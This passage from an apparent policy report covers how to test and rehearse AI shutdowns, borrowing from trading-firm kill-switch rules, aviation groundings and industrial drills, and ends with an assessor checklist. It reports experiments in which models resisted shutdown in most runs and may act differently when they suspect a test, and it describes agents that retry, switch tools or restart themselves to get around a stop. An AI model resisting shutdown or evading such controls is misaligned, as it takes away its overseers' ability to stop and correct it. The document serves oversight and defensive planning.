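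In a drill, people also know what the alarm means. When alarms sounded at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in November 2014, operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A good drill therefore begins with an alarm that looks like an ordinary fault. If drills are frequent, however, staff may mistake a real alarm for another exercise.

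A person who orders a stop in a drill risks nothing. Pilots practise abandoning a landing, yet they rarely do it when an approach becomes unstable. Practice shows that they can carry out the manoeuvre, but it doesn't test whether they will choose to. A drill tests that choice only if responders believe the alarm is real, and they may suspect it isn't.

The AI system may also behave differently in a drill than in a real emergency. In the sabotage experiments mentioned earlier, some models resisted shutdown in up to 97 percent of runs, but Perez cautions that models often suspect they are being tested. If an agent stops in a drill, that is therefore weak evidence that people could stop one that resists shutdown or that an intruder has taken over. Engineers should also write a test program that retries, switches tools and restarts itself, and practice stopping it.

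For these reasons, the failure rate is probably higher in an emergency than in drills, and an assessor should treat 3/n as optimistic.

### How trading firms test their kill switches

Financial regulators already require something similar for automated trading software. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone. Compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

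Cancelling an order does not reverse a completed trade. Firms therefore also need a plan for the orders and investments that remain, and must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorder in the market.

The testing duties cover machines, people and paperwork:

- **Stress tests.** Every year, the firm tests its systems and controls, including the kill function, at twice the highest message traffic and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The tests must not affect live trading.
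- **Continuity.** The firm reviews and tests its continuity arrangements every year. These include a policy on using the kill function, staff training and ways to shut algorithms down.
- **Contacts.** The firm periodically tests whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.
- **Review.** Risk managers write an annual report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it. The firm must correct any deficiencies.

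The regulation also requires a trading system to switch off automatically if an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee re-enables it.

AI developers could copy much of this, particularly the tests at twice the normal load and the named person who controls the restart. But one clean test a year is weak evidence, because a firm would need 30 years of them to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to about 10 percent. Keeping stress tests away from live systems protects the market, but the tests can then miss faults that exist only there. A runaway algorithm like Knight Capital's might also send far more than twice the usual traffic.

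Firms don't always test well even when the law requires it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, checked how a sample of trading firms complied with the British version of the rules and published the results in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that most of the ten firms understood their duties but that compliance varied significantly, with shortcomings in testing and deployment. Reed Smith's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists inconsistent testing records, outdated documents and unclear ownership of controls. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, or formal assurances, to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

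It is unclear whether any AI company published shutdown drill results in 2025 or 2026, so an assessor should ask each company for its own. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard comes close to one of the measures. According to Perez, it calls for developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every endpoint (every place where the software runs). Such written estimates are weaker evidence than timed tests.

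### Restarting the system

Perez found no law or policy in his survey of AI rules that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Aviation has a much fuller procedure. The American regulator lifted its 2019 ban on the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly again. Boeing changed the software, and pilots needed new training. When the regulator grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, airlines had to modify the battery by an approved method before flying the aircraft again.

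The aircraft returned once there was proof that the risk was gone. Neither order set a date for the return or required investigators to finish explaining the accidents first. Proof that the risk is gone is a sensible standard for AI too, because a developer may never learn exactly why a model misbehaved. The developer should reproduce the fault on a saved copy, show that the correction blocks it and its obvious variations, and have someone outside the team repeat the test. The developer should also repair and retest any part of the shutdown mechanism that failed.

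#### Authority and records

The independent person named in the company's authority rule should approve the restart, not whoever loses revenue while the system is off. If a government ordered the stop, the order should name who certifies that the conditions for restart are met. Customers and hosts that disconnected the system should each decide when to reconnect it.

All of this requires records, so before repairs begin, the company should save the model's weights, settings and instructions, the logs, the unfinished jobs, a list of what the agent could access, and an account of who decided what. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require providers to store the relevant records when they stop a service because of a major security threat. Perez also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records, where an agent cannot alter them, and practise restoring them.

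The halted system also needs a lock. After the Lac-Mégantic train disaster, Canada ordered railways to protect unattended locomotives from intruders and to remove the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel. The equivalent for an AI system is a block on restarting that no deployment tool or single employee can lift by accident.

#### Returning in stages

A system can return in four stages, much as Mythos 5 came back to known users before Fable 5 returned to the public:

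1. It handles recorded jobs in isolation.
2. It works for a few volunteers, with permission to read but not to change anything.
3. It regains its normal permissions for a limited share of users.
4. It returns to everyone, with extra monitoring for a while.

The 3/n rule also helps set how long a stage should last. Suppose the booking agent wrongly cancelled one appointment in every 2,000 jobs. The software firm then needs about 6,000 jobs without a wrong cancellation to be reasonably confident that the fault has become rarer. If the agent normally handles 20,000 jobs a day, reaching 6,000 would take 30 days at 1 percent of that traffic and three days at 10 percent. An overcautious first stage can therefore keep most customers waiting for a month. Testing the agent on recorded jobs can provide some of the evidence faster, though those jobs may lack whatever set off the fault.

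Before each stage, the company should write down which results would send the system back. It should also check old jobs before releasing them, since the fault may have created some of them.

#### Neither too soon nor never

Pressure to restart a system begins as soon as it is shut down. In July 2026 OpenAI resumed its hacking tests before it understood the warnings it had received, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. Requiring evidence about the cause of the warnings before the restart might have prevented the break-in, but a fixed waiting period would not necessarily have done so.

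A temporary stop can also drag on, because the official who lifts it will take the blame if harm follows, while few people will blame her for another month's delay. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. When a court blocked the order, the government replaced it with another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself must have caused some of this, but the episode shows that a temporary stop can do lasting damage.

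Perez also favours giving government orders an expiry date, like the one suggested earlier. A company's own stops need a different rule, because a missed deadline shouldn't switch a dangerous system back on. The company could review each stop after three days, after two weeks and then every month. At each review, the approver would have to restart the system, extend the stop with fresh written reasons, or retire the system and help customers move. If the approver does nothing, the system stays off and the decision goes to the board.

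### A checklist for an assessor

A policy document is evidence only of what a company intends, so the checklist asks for records of what it has done.

| What to check | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The inventory covers every place where the system runs | A dated list with a contact for each place, and a comparison with the hosts' own records |
| The company knows its coverage | Figures for full cooperation, partial cooperation and the developer acting alone |
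| A stop reaches every copy | Drill logs that give the time of the last copy stopped, with confirmation from hosts or gateways |
| Narrow stops work | Recent tests on one account and one region |
| Somebody can decide at any hour | Written authority, a duty rota, and response times from unannounced calls at night and weekends |
| Responders take unclear alarms seriously | An outsider's review of a sample of dismissed alarms |
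| Only authorised people can order a stop | Tests in which the controls rejected forged and repeated orders |
| The agent can't change the controls | A list of its permissions, and results from a test program that tried to get around a stop |
| Halting leaves a safe state | A definition for each kind of job, and results from stops in the middle of a job |
| The fallback can carry essential work | Results from a busy period, with confirmation from essential customers |
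| The record supports the reliability claimed | The number of comparable drills, every failure, the resulting bound, and major changes since |
| The company counts the cost of stops | Customers' losses, false stops and missed stops, including those from drills |
| The company fixes what drills uncover | An owner, a correction date and a new test for each fault |
| The system can return safely and on time | A named approver, the required evidence, stages, review dates and a rehearsed restart |
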